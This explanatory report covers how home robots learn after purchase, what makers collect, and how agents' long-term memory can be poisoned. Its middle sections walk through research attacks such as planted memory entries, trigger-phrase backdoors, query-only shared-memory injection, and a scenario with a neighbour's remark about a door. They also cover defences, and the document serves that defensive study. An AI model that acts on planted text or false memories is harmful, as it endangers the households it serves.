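# Learning from user conversations in home robots: data poisoning, behavioural drift and shared knowledge across a fleet

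## How home robots keep learning after they are sold

A home robot is a machine that moves or talks in a household, such as a vacuum cleaner, a robot pet, a companion for an older person or, more recently, a humanoid that does chores. Most home robots change after purchase because their makers send out new software. Some also learn, by storing what their owners tell them, tracking which behaviour earns praise, or sending recordings to the maker, whose engineers use them to improve a model that many robots run. A fleet is all the robots from one maker that use the same cloud service or model. Pooling means combining what many robots have recorded or learned into something they all use.

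Makers learn from customers' homes partly because the data is hard to get anywhere else. *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier, 2024) relays a 2020 blog post by two engineers at Ecovacs, the Chinese maker of Deebot vacuum cleaners. They could find no public dataset that showed household objects from floor level, so they began collecting their own. But a household can also teach a robot the wrong things, by accident or on purpose, and when makers pool what their robots learn, the effects reach households that had no part in causing them.

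### Pepper, aibo and NEO

In June 2014, the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank and the French robot maker Aldebaran promised to bring this idea to the mass market with Pepper, a waist-high humanoid for families with a base price of 198,000 yen (then a little under $2,000). The announcement (SoftBank, 2014) quoted SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, on a "Cloud AI, which evolves with collective wisdom". The launch slides (SoftBank, 2014) described a "Private AI" that would learn one family's habits and likes, and a "Cloud AI" that would share collective wisdom worldwide. *SoftBank Launches $2K Personal Robot That Feels Emotions, Evolves* (Wagner, 2014) reported Son as saying that "anything good" would be collected and "learned by everyone", with privacy protected. The robots would record emotionally intense events, such as a child's birthday party, in detail and compress dull ones, such as an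 evening of television.

The robot was meant to learn from praise. In the slides, a person shows joy, an "emotional engine" turns that feeling into numbers, and the robot seeks more of the same. A robot that measures success by praise can only pass on what people praised, so Son's "anything good" could include things that were not good for them.

It is unclear how much of this SoftBank built. The announcement listed learning from daily interactions only as a capability "being planned" for the commercial launch, then due in February 2015. Pepper went on sale that June, in a first batch of 1,000. By then SoftBank (2015) was advertising artificial emotions and about 200 apps, and no longer mentioned collective wisdom. The emotion functions made Pepper respond to its household. For example, it might sigh or raise its voice depending on whether it recognised the people around it or whether the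 lights had gone down. But these moods were temporary, and SoftBank did not describe them as carrying over from one family's robot to another's.

Sony announced the robot dog aibo in November 2017. According to Sony's *Entertainment Robot "aibo" Announced*, the dog detects words of praise, smiles and scratches on the head and back, and remembers which actions brought them. With the owner's permission, it also collects data from these interactions and gains access, through the cloud, to knowledge accumulated between other owners and their dogs. The Next Web's *Sony's Aibo robot dog is making a comeback* (2017) described this feature as learning from other robot dogs' behaviour on the network. Sony does not specify what form the shared knowledge takes. It could be a list of tricks that owners tend to like or a retrained model, and these would fail in different ways.

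The newest of the three products is NEO, a humanoid for household chores from the Californian company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026). Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The method that 1X (2026) describes generates a video first. The owner's request and a picture from NEO's camera go to a server, where a "world model", a video generator that predicts how a scene will unfold, produces a short clip of NEO doing the task. A second model works out which movements would take the robot from one frame of the clip to the next, and NEO carries them out. In January 2026, generating five seconds of video took 11 seconds, and working out the movements took one more.

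1X built the world model on a video generator with 14 billion weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that training changes. It trained this generator further on 900 hours of first-person video of people, and then on 70 hours of robot data. It used another 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random motions, to train the model that extracts the movements. Presumably little of this data came from customers' homes, since 1X was promising its early buyers delivery in 2026. But 1X describes a "flywheel" in which NEO's own experience drives further improvement, and in a press release the same day it presents data that NEO collects itself as the way to overcome the bottleneck of relying on human operators.

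In *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn*, a company spokesperson described the loop in more modest terms. A NEO records video linked to a particular prompt, and the company feeds that video back into the world model, then sends the improved model to the whole network of robots. The robot does not learn a new task immediately.

People teach NEO as well. Fortune (2026) reported that for complicated jobs, such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot's body and cameras, which also helps train it. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot, it did none of its tasks autonomously. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, buyers in the first round have to agree to such sessions but can set the hours in an app. It also quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". The first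 consumer deployments have since begun, according to Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile for investors.

### Where the learning lands

What a home robot learns after it is sold is usually stored in one of three places. The first is the robot's own long-term memory, which holds notes that it saves after one conversation and retrieves in later ones, without any change to its model's weights. The second is a shared store in the maker's cloud, a collection of such notes or records that every robot can look up. The third is the weights of a model that the whole fleet runs.

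| Where the change lands | Who can write to it | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot's long-term memory | Anyone the robot hears or sees; the maker | In the next conversation, sometimes sooner | Delete the entry, or reset the robot |
| A store shared by the fleet | Every household that contributes; the maker | At the next lookup by any robot | Delete the entry in the cloud, and any copies |
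| The weights of a shared model | The maker directly; households only through training data | After the next training run and release | Return to an earlier version, or train again without the bad data |

A robot's own memory is the easiest part of its learning to influence. Unless the robot checks who is speaking, a guest, a child or a television can add an entry just as the owner can. Makers can limit what users are able to change. Sony (2019) announced that owners could write their own programs for its robot dog, aibo, but that these programs could only trigger actions, not alter the dog's emotion, character or mood. Owners shape those through how they raise the dog.

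An owner can easily wipe an aibo by selecting "Initialize aibo" in the app, which Sony strongly advises doing before giving the dog away. Removing one false entry is harder, because somebody has to notice it and the app has to show entries one by one. Many AI services now let users see what the company has stored and delete single memories, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Sony explains in *Getting to know aibo* that its cloud service regularly backs up what an aibo has learned. A backup made after a false entry was stored also contains that entry, which complicates the repair.

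A mistake in a shared store can spread quickly to other robots. If one robot stores the false claim that a certain cleaning fluid is safe on a hot stove, any other robot that looks up the subject can repeat it minutes later, without its owner installing anything. Deleting the claim from the cloud works just as fast, provided the maker can find the entry and other robots have not already copied it into their own memories. Finding the entry is much easier if the maker kept a record of what each robot contributed. Pepper's "Cloud AI" and aibo's accumulated knowledge may both be stores of this kind, but the two companies' descriptions would fit a retrained model equally well.

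A household can affect the weights of a shared model only through the recordings, ratings and demonstrations that the maker accepts for training, so the maker's choice of data is an early defence against bad examples. 1X, for instance, filtered the robot data for its world model to keep only table-top work with the robot's hands in view. The company described this as a data quality measure, and such a filter would not stop a bad example that looks like ordinary table-top work.

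New weights reach robots slowly because the maker has to collect data, train, test and release. Many software makers deliberately add delay with a staged release, sending an update to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Where the model runs on a server, as 1X's does, the release itself can be very quick. Once the company switches the server to new weights, every robot that calls it may behave differently at its next request.

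Such a change is also the most awkward of the three to undo. None of the model's 14 billion numbers corresponds to a single conversation, so the maker has no entry to delete. It can return robots to an earlier version of the model or of the stored knowledge (a rollback), but they then lose anything useful they have learned since. It can also train the model again without the bad data, if it can still tell which data was bad. Deleting a recording after training does not change the model.

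Some learning fits the table less neatly. Miko, an Indian company that makes a talking robot for children, trains the model that recognises the wake word separately on each robot. Under Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), the result stays on the device, so each robot's weight changes affect only one home. A maker that wanted its fleet to benefit from this kind of training without collecting recordings could use federated learning, in which each device learns on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a server. The server then needs some protection against false changes, such as robust aggregation, which combines device updates using rules that limit the influence of a few extreme or false ones.

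### What leaves the home, and what makers train on

To its owner, a robot that remembers conversations looks much like one whose maker trains on them, because both seem to know more over time. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot chatbot control separately whether it trains models on their conversations and whether Copilot personalises its answers using remembered details such as names, interests and goals. Researchers found that six leading US chatbot companies feed user inputs back into their models, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Axios reported that some services train only with a user's permission, while others do so unless the user objects.

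Much less public information is available about home robots. None of the makers discussed here says it trains a shared language model on what people say to its robots. One rules out doing so itself, and the others leave the possibility open to varying degrees.

Kata Friends, a robot pet from the smart-home company SwitchBot, is the clearest case of a robot that remembers conversations without training on them. According to SwitchBot's *AI Dialogue Function Privacy Policy*, the pet sends speech to an outside company that converts it to text, and OpenAI's GPT model then generates a reply. SwitchBot stores the text of both sides of the conversation on its own servers to give the pet a memory, and promises not to use voice or text for model training. This promise covers only SwitchBot. For processing by the two outside companies, SwitchBot refers owners to the agreements with each company.

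Miko states that it does not use a child's personal data to train any AI model and that it deletes audio as soon as it has a transcript. It keeps the transcripts, stripped of personal data, until the family's account is deleted. Read strictly, the promise about personal data does not cover these stripped transcripts, and Miko does not say whether it trains on them. In the same policy, it also reserves the right to use voice interactions to improve its voice recognition software, which is hard to reconcile with its other statements.

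ElliQ, a table-top companion for older people, starts conversations on its own and remembers context for later ones, according to its maker, Intuition Robotics. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to collect the text, audio and video of conversations and to use personal information to "further develop, customize, expand, and improve" its services, drawing on users' "common or personal preferences". Such improvements could include retraining a model or only changing a menu, so the company's legal terms don't establish whether it also uses conversations for training. The company keeps personal information for at least six years after a customer stops using the service.

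Ecovacs confirmed that it trains its AI model on recordings from owners who had joined its "Product Improvement Program", and said that the machine removes identifying information before upload. Schneier found no statement on whether audio was used in training. The privacy policy that Schneier quotes allows the company to collect voice recordings, as well as photos, videos and maps of the home, and to keep using recordings that an owner has deleted in the app. However, Ecovacs told customers in *Is the original voice recording saved on the server?* (2022) that it stores no original voice data. The practice may have changed between 2022 and 2024, or the policy may reserve a right that the company does not use.

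Reports agree that aibo processes sound on its own computer and does not send audio. *Robot dog may bury your privacy* (Cowan, 2019) quotes a privacy policy under which Sony may collect the content of a command, the owner's tone, and how the dog interpreted and responded to it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised a CNET investigation which found that Sony cannot hear the household but can see how the dog responds to it. These records are more useful for learning than the audio. A record that an owner gave a command in an angry voice and that the dog then lay down is enough to adjust its behaviour. The cloud also holds photos and what the dog has learned about its surroundings. These reports date from 2019, and Sony may have changed the details since.

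1X is the most open about why it collects data from its robot, NEO, but the details are the least documented. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X telling customers that data from real tasks builds NEO's "base intelligence" and that owners can opt out. It is unclear how opting out works when the first buyers have to accept remote sessions; owners may be able to allow the sessions but refuse to have them used for training. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website, orders and newsletters, and does not mention what the robot's cameras and microphones upload. The contract that buyers sign may contain more detail. The public evidence shows that video of tasks is used for training, but not what happens to speech.

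Most of what researchers know about corrupted conversations comes from chatbots, whose makers are known to train on user conversations. These findings apply to a home robot only to the extent that its maker does the same.

### Poisoning, drift, manipulated instructions and hacking

Robots misbehave for many reasons, and four of them are easy to confuse.

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may never touch the robot that eventually misbehaves. One form of poisoning, the backdoor, causes behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or an object, is present. A robot with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test because the testers do not know the trigger. Researchers usually describe poisoning attacks by the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the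 attacker has corrupted, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted.

Behavioural drift is a gradual, unintended change in behaviour caused by continued learning, and it can happen without an attacker. Home robots are often sold on their ability to change, so not every change is drift. Sony, for example, tells owners that an aibo may grow "clingy or wild" depending on how they raise it. A robot that reminds people to take their tablets would be drifting if it grew steadily less insistent because its owners praised it for leaving them alone.

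Someone can manipulate a home robot into doing something its maker meant to rule out by phrasing a request cunningly or leaving a printed note where the camera will see it. The effect normally ends with the conversation. It lasts longer, and counts as poisoning, if the robot saves the instruction to its long-term memory or the maker later trains on the conversation log.

Ordinary hacking does not rely on a robot's ability to learn. In 2024, for example, a researcher used a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of an Ecovacs vacuum cleaner to take over its computer and stream live pictures and sound from a consenting participant's home (OECD, *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks*, 2024). An intruder with that kind of access could also plant false memories or training data, so a break-in can be the first step of a poisoning attack.

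Closing the Bluetooth flaw ends the break-in, and starting a new conversation clears the manipulated instruction. Neither remedy fixes poisoning or drift, because the fault lies in what the robot has learned. Poisoning and drift can also produce identical behaviour. If a robot has begun to recommend one brand of vitamin pill, its behaviour alone does not show whether a competitor's marketing department arranged this or a few thousand owners liked hearing about vitamins.

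### An invented fleet

To make the proportions concrete, suppose one maker has sold 20,000 talking robots that all run the same language model. That number is realistic. IEEE Spectrum's *Sony's Aibo Robot Dog Is Coming to America* reports that Sony had sold 20,000 of the new aibos in Japan by the time it brought the dog to the United States in 2018. Each month, owners rate five of their robot's replies as good or bad, which gives the maker 100,000 ratings a month. The maker uses them for preference tuning, which trains the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. No maker discussed above is known to do exactly this.

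One household supplies 5 of the 100,000 ratings, or 0.005%. An attacker who wants to poison 1% of the ratings needs 1,000 of them, which means buying or taking over 200 robots and using every rating from each.

An attacker who targets a single subject can supply a much larger share of the ratings on it. If 400 of the month's ratings concern medicines, twenty robots whose owners spend all five ratings on that subject would supply a quarter of them, but still only 0.1% of the month's total. A maker that watches only the overall figure would notice almost nothing. To find out whether the attack had worked, it would have to test the tuned model with questions about medicines. If it asked 200 such questions and got the answer the attacker wanted 30 times, the attack success rate would be 15%.

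## False entries in a robot's long-term memory

After a conversation, the software of a robot with long-term memory stores notes on what seems worth keeping. Now and then it merges or summarises old notes. When a new request comes in, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and gives them to the language model, which acts on them.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle with two functions. After session $t$, the memory becomes $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $\tau_t$ is the record of that session and $U$ covers all the writing, merging and rewriting. Before the session, the system fetches $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, the stored text its search returns for the new request $x_t$. The model receives $c_t$ and the request, but not the earlier conversations. If $U$ drops the name of the person who said something, no later step can restore it.

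Suppose that Margaret, who lives alone, has a robot that can work her door locks. Her neighbour Tom visits and says it would be easier if the back door stayed unlocked in the evenings. Margaret does not answer. Three weeks later, she asks the robot to close up the house for the night. It locks the front door but leaves the back door unlocked, because it stored Tom's remark in its memory as Margaret's preference. It would have made the same false entry whether Tom meant nothing by the remark or was planning a burglary.

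Nearly all the tests described below used software agents, programs in which a language model reads email, edits files, shops or looks up records on someone's behalf. The attacker's text usually reached them through a document or a chat window. A robot can also pick it up from anything people say or show in the room, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) counts any context that can influence what an agent stores as a possible route of attack. The harm also differs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour as the danger of memory poisoning for machines that move. OWASP, a software security foundation, also includes memory poisoning among its threats to AI agents.

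### From a remark to a standing wish

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which agents write to memory. Someone may explicitly tell the agent to remember something. The maker may give the model a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. The system may summarise a conversation when it ends or grows too long. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Tom didn't tell the robot to remember anything, but a vague instruction to save useful facts about the household, or a summary at the end of the visit, would be enough to put what he said into memory.

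To measure how often these attacks succeed, the same researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. In each case, the agent comes across the attacker's text while doing an ordinary job, such as handling email or files. A language model then checks whether the false entry is in memory. In a separate session, the researchers give the agent a related request and check whether the entry changes its behaviour. For each of the six classes of attack, the table gives the share of cases in which the false entry was written to memory, followed by the share of those entries that later changed the agent's behaviour.

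| Attack class | What the attacker relies on | OpenClaw: written / then acted on | HERMES: written / then acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The agent obeys an instruction to remember something | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command | The user says an ordinary "yes", which sets off the instruction | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
| Repetition | The summariser treats repeated statements as important | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
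| Plausible fact | The claim fits a vague rule about what to save | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False precedent | The text looks like the record of a past success | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Poisoned procedure | The agent saves a task, including a harmful step, as a skill | Not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |

The headline attack success rate, an average of 50.46%, counts all entries that reached the memory, even if they never changed behaviour. On average, 41.05% of those entries changed behaviour later. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives the chance that an attack both reaches the memory and later changes behaviour, which is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

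Both agents ran on the same language model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves notes more readily and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls the search tool. Companies that sell companion robots on their ability to remember have good commercial reasons to make them handle memory as HERMES does.

Tom's remark is most like a plausible fact, since nothing in its wording is suspicious. But MPBench does not quite cover his case, because Dash and colleagues excluded attackers who speak to the agent as its user, which is what a visitor in the kitchen does.

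A test in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. The researchers made seven pairs of variants from each of 50 records of customer-service conversations, 350 pairs in all. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user makes it and in the other it comes from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven language models then summarised the conversations, each using seven methods of writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and method, some claims that the user had never made or approved went into memory as if the user had. The remaining combination avoided this mistake only by saving none of those claims.

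On average, the systems left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not backed, kept 8.2% with the source intact, and stored 17.8% with more authority than the source allowed. About two in three of the claims that entered memory were therefore stored with too much authority. The omissions hid much of the problem. When the researchers required a basic summariser to keep the claim, the share stored with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who spoke, how certain they were and whether the user had agreed reduced it to 9.9%.

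The claim itself can be true. Tom did say that an unlocked door would be easier, and a note recording this under his name would do no harm.

### Surviving later conversations

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversation would displace a false memory, using an attacker who can only talk to the agent. They gave a personal, a medical and a financial assistant 2,000 harmless memories each and then planted one false entry in a single turn of conversation. The entry is a backdoor that links a trigger phrase to false advice.

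Many memory systems discard odd phrases and split unrelated statements into separate notes, which would break the link between the trigger and the false advice. The attack avoids this by making the trigger look like a name and connecting it to the advice in one coherent statement. In tests with three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store, the assistants followed the false advice in 77% to 95% of the questions that contained the trigger.

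The researchers then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue before testing again. Between 10 and 40 rounds, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 92% where the system merged notes, from 96% to 95% where it updated old notes with new information, and from 95% to 90% where it let notes lapse. Merging did more damage to the true memories, with accuracy on ordinary questions falling from 93% to 81% over the same 40 rounds.

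Wang and colleagues engineered their entry to survive, but Tom's remark may survive without such engineering. In tests on 20 models, *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found that false facts were corrected when they conflicted with what a model learned in training, but false preferences were not. No model learns in training how Margaret likes her back door, and no later conversation will contradict the note unless she happens to bring the subject up.

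Ordinary memory upkeep defeats some crude attacks. One earlier attack has to store the same text hundreds of times, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that simply removing duplicates would stop it.

### Retrieval and action

A stored note has no effect until the system retrieves it. To track retrieval, Yang and colleagues built 155 runs, each a chain of 3 to 60 work sessions with one shared memory. In 93 runs the agent does only one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or team chat). In 31 it switches among all four, and the last 31 repeat these mixed runs with about 48 earlier conversations already in memory. The attacker's text appears once, in something the agent reads, normally during the first session, and the attacker does nothing after that.

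All five memory systems tested were susceptible. The table shows the results for the 93 single-subject runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. The first three columns of figures are for plain attack text. The last column is for text that another model had repeatedly revised to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Text reached memory | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs in which the attacker succeeded at least once | The same, with tuned text |
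|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the five systems readily stored the attacker's text, but they differed more in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM searches whole session notes and Memora can follow links back to an original episode, so both kept retrieving the text. Graphiti stored it too, but its searches return short extracted facts that often omit the harmful part. Even when a system retrieved the plain text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter of those sessions, or 14% with Mem0.

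Agents were also less likely to act on the entry when the task concerned a different subject. This does little to protect Margaret. A note about the back door can go unused for weeks because no one mentions the door, and then be the best match in the robot's memory when she talks about locking up.

A false entry loses influence as it ages and as other entries accumulate, though not equally in every system. In the mixed runs, the effect shrank over later sessions with four of the systems. With Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions, which fits Letta's design of keeping a core of notes in view at all times. But when the memory already held dozens of harmless conversations, Letta's figure was zero, perhaps because those conversations influenced what got into the core. Under the same conditions, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora.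 If home robots behave like Letta, a false entry is most dangerous in the robot's first weeks in a household.

### When the robot copies its own mistake

A false entry can last through persistence, where the original note stays in memory and the system keeps retrieving it. It can also last through propagation, where later sessions write the false content into new notes or into old ones that used to be harmless.

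False content can also spread through the robot's own behaviour. Suppose Margaret's robot leaves the back door unlocked one evening. The next summary may record that the robot left the door unlocked as usual. The note accurately reports an action from the robot's own log, but it makes the mistake look like a settled habit. Yang and colleagues kept retrieved memories out of the records from which their systems wrote new notes, so that the systems would not simply copy old text back in. The false content still spread in all five systems.

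With A-MEM and plain attack text, 60% of the sessions in which false content resurfaced involved only the original note, 8% involved only copies and 32% involved both. With tuned text, the shares were 37%, 13% and 50%, so nearly two-thirds of those sessions involved at least one copy, which deleting the original alone would not have removed.

Dash and colleagues note that when an agent refines its own procedures, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated, including a step an attacker added, and builds later revisions around that step.

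Deleting a false entry may therefore not be enough to correct the robot's memory. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that people talk to, argues that when a user withdraws a preference, the system may also have to cancel other preferences it derived from that one and plans it has already made. Margaret's robot could do this only if each note kept a link to the notes and events it came from.

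### Private and shared memories

Tom had to be in Margaret's kitchen, but if her robot drew on a memory shared with other users, a stranger could have planted the note from anywhere. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker with no special access can plant false entries in a shared memory just by asking the agent questions. The attack, MINJA, assumes an agent that stores past questions and answers from all its users and retrieves similar ones as examples.

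In one version, the attacker wants questions about one hospital patient to return another patient's data. The first questions include a false explanation of why the agent should look under the other patient's name. The agent does so, and the exchange goes into the shared memory. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation, and the agent imitates its earlier answers. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions paired with wrong reasoning. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these exchanges and follows their example.

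The researchers tested this on a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. For each target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted the false reasoning, and 76.8% of later questions about the target then produced it. The average for this second rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

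These memories were tiny and stored nearly everything. When the researchers raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on that hospital database fell from 69% to 31%, though it barely changed for the shopping agent. Wang and colleagues later tried MINJA on the three memory systems that select and rewrite their notes, and it succeeded in only 1% to 26% of cases. A store shared by 20,000 robots would hold far more records than any of these. But few households may ever ask about a particular cleaning fluid, so a handful of false records could still be the closest match for a question about it.

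Giving each household its own memory closes this route but gives up the shared learning that makers advertise. It does not stop Tom or, as Dong and colleagues point out, someone who takes over Margaret's account. It also does not stop false content in a web page or email that her robot reads for her. Where a maker does share notes, *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that saving something to a shared memory should keep or narrow the range of people it applies to, and never silently widen it. Under that rule, a wish about one house could not become advice for all of them. Contamination between users of the same agent can also happen without malice, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *No Attacker Needed*.

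An attack on one robot could also spread to others in the same home. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a system that plans for two robots, called Alice and Bob, and put the attacker's text only where Alice would observe it. When a single call to the language model chose actions for both robots, Bob was affected in 60% of runs in one batch and 100% in another. Making a separate call for each robot stopped the spread, even though the robots still shared a memory and a planner, but it did not protect a robot that observed the text itself. Each condition had only five runs, so the percentages are rough.

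To deal with Tom, the robot has to keep each household member's information separate. *EgoMem* (2025), a memory design whose intended uses include home robots, stores each person's facts and preferences under a numerical profile of their face and voice. Recognising the speaker helps but does not solve the problem. In a test of *AFA* (2026), an assistant for shared homes, it raised the accuracy of personalised answers from 35.7% to 61.3%. *CarryOn* (2026) tested separate user profiles on a real robot and had users revise preferences that the robot had already stored. The robot retained preferences and followed the revised ones in 20 of 24 subtasks, but nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead it.

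### Recording who said what

The most direct fix is to store the source of each note alongside its content. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. When the note did not mention its source, the models took the action in 50.3% of cases where they had no authority to and 49.4% of cases where they did, so they could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the text of the note lowered the unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the note could authorise lowered them to 5.8%, and using both lowered them to 2.7%.

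Those labels were correct by construction. In a full test, a language model had to work out each note's label by finding the message that supported it. With the protection, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks (140, compared with 139 before).

These labels would be harder to apply in a home because they depend on knowing whether a message came from the user, the assistant or an outside tool, which is always clear in chat software. Tom and Margaret talk into the same microphone, so a robot that copied this scheme would label the remark as the user's and authorise it. Accurate labels would require the robot to recognise who is speaking. Treating everything from a mixed conversation as untrustworthy does not solve the problem. When the researchers gave each note the lowest authority of any source in the conversation, unauthorised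 actions dropped to 5.1%, and so did legitimate ones.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more graduated rule. Its "memory firewall" records each note's source, trust level and every transformation it has gone through, and summarising a note can never raise its authority. A check before each action then takes the action's risk into account. Under such a rule, Margaret's robot could use Tom's remark to bring up the back door, but not to leave the door open.

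### Asking, expiring and filtering

The robot could also ask Margaret, but questions interrupt her, and people who are asked many questions get used to saying yes. MPBench's conditional commands exploit this habit by taking effect when the user gives an ordinary "yes". They got into memory in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES. A useful question would therefore name the person and the wish, so that Margaret knows she is agreeing to Tom's suggestion about her back door. The robot could keep the number of questions down by asking only when it is about to take an action that matters.

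Expiry dates limit how long a false note can do harm, and they clear out notes that were true until the household's routines changed. They are a weak defence against a deliberate attacker because, as Dong and colleagues observe, the attacker can plant the note just before the victim uses the system. Expiry also removes genuine requests from Margaret. In the MemPoison test with lapsing notes, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 94% to 86% over 40 rounds of dialogue, a bigger loss than the attacker suffered.

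Filters that screen text before it reaches memory work best on crude attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to spot malicious instructions. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks and flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of attacks with telltale wording but only 42.5% of those without. The worst filter caught 23% of the attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless texts. When the MINJA researchers asked GPT-4o to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 attack questions on one hospital database but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

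Another kind of filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Wang and colleagues found that the strictest setting cut their attack's success rate to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. When a second model reworded every note and question, the attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

The choice of model for writing memories may matter more than an added filter. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from notes that another component had written, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In the HERMES agent, where the same model also chose what to save, it succeeded 12% of the time. Three other models in that agent followed the false advice every time. The planted note in HERMES was a harmful medical recommendation, which a careful model has much more reason to refuse than a neighbour's remark about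 a door.

### A gateway between notes and motors

Some false notes will get past these defences, so it matters what a note can make the robot do. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot, 2026) describes PHILIA, a system for Astribot's S1 robots in which stored text cannot command the motors directly. Each robot has a gateway that publishes a list of available actions, such as looking at a scene, going to a named place or running a particular handling skill. The assistant must turn its plan into a structured request for an action on that list. Before passing the request on, the system checks that the action is authorised and, where necessary, confirmed, and that the robot is ready. Software on the robot then handles movement and real-time safety.

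These checks take time, and the model that Astribot uses took a median of 3.6 seconds to match a request to an item on the list. A complete turn involving the robot took a median of 25 seconds, and nearly five minutes in the slowest 1% of cases. Explicit stop commands skip the planning. In a test with 483 utterances, the leading models picked the right item for 89% to 94% of robot requests. The Claude models also rejected every utterance unrelated to the robot, while a small model that can run locally rejected 81%.

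Astribot reports no test with false memories. PHILIA inherits its memory from OpenClaw, where about a third of the MPBench attacks succeeded in writing an entry to memory. An owner can at least read and edit the notes, because they are plain text files. In one demonstration, a user mentions usually having sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, and the robot later uses that preference in a related task. A false breakfast preference would also pass through the gateway, because fetching a sandwich is a permitted action.

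Margaret's robot, too, would be permitted to operate the locks. To protect her, the maker would need a specific rule at the gateway that prevents the robot from leaving an outside door unlocked overnight on the basis of a stored note alone. The robot would have to hear the instruction from Margaret that evening, which would mean asking her one more question at bedtime.

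## Learning from what people say, and telling helpful users from hostile ones

A false note in a robot's own memory mostly affects one household, but when a maker trains a shared model on what its customers say, a hostile customer can change how that model talks to everybody. The best-known warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within a day.

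### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the manner of a teenage girl. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers first trained it on anonymised public data and some material by professional comedians. After release, Tay was meant to find patterns in what people said to it and use them in later conversations. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay also recorded each person's conversations to tailor its speech to that person.

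A few hours later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Within 16 hours, Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive.

Much of the abuse involved no learning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone make it repeat their words, and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had just typed. Switching off that function would have stopped the copied tweets.

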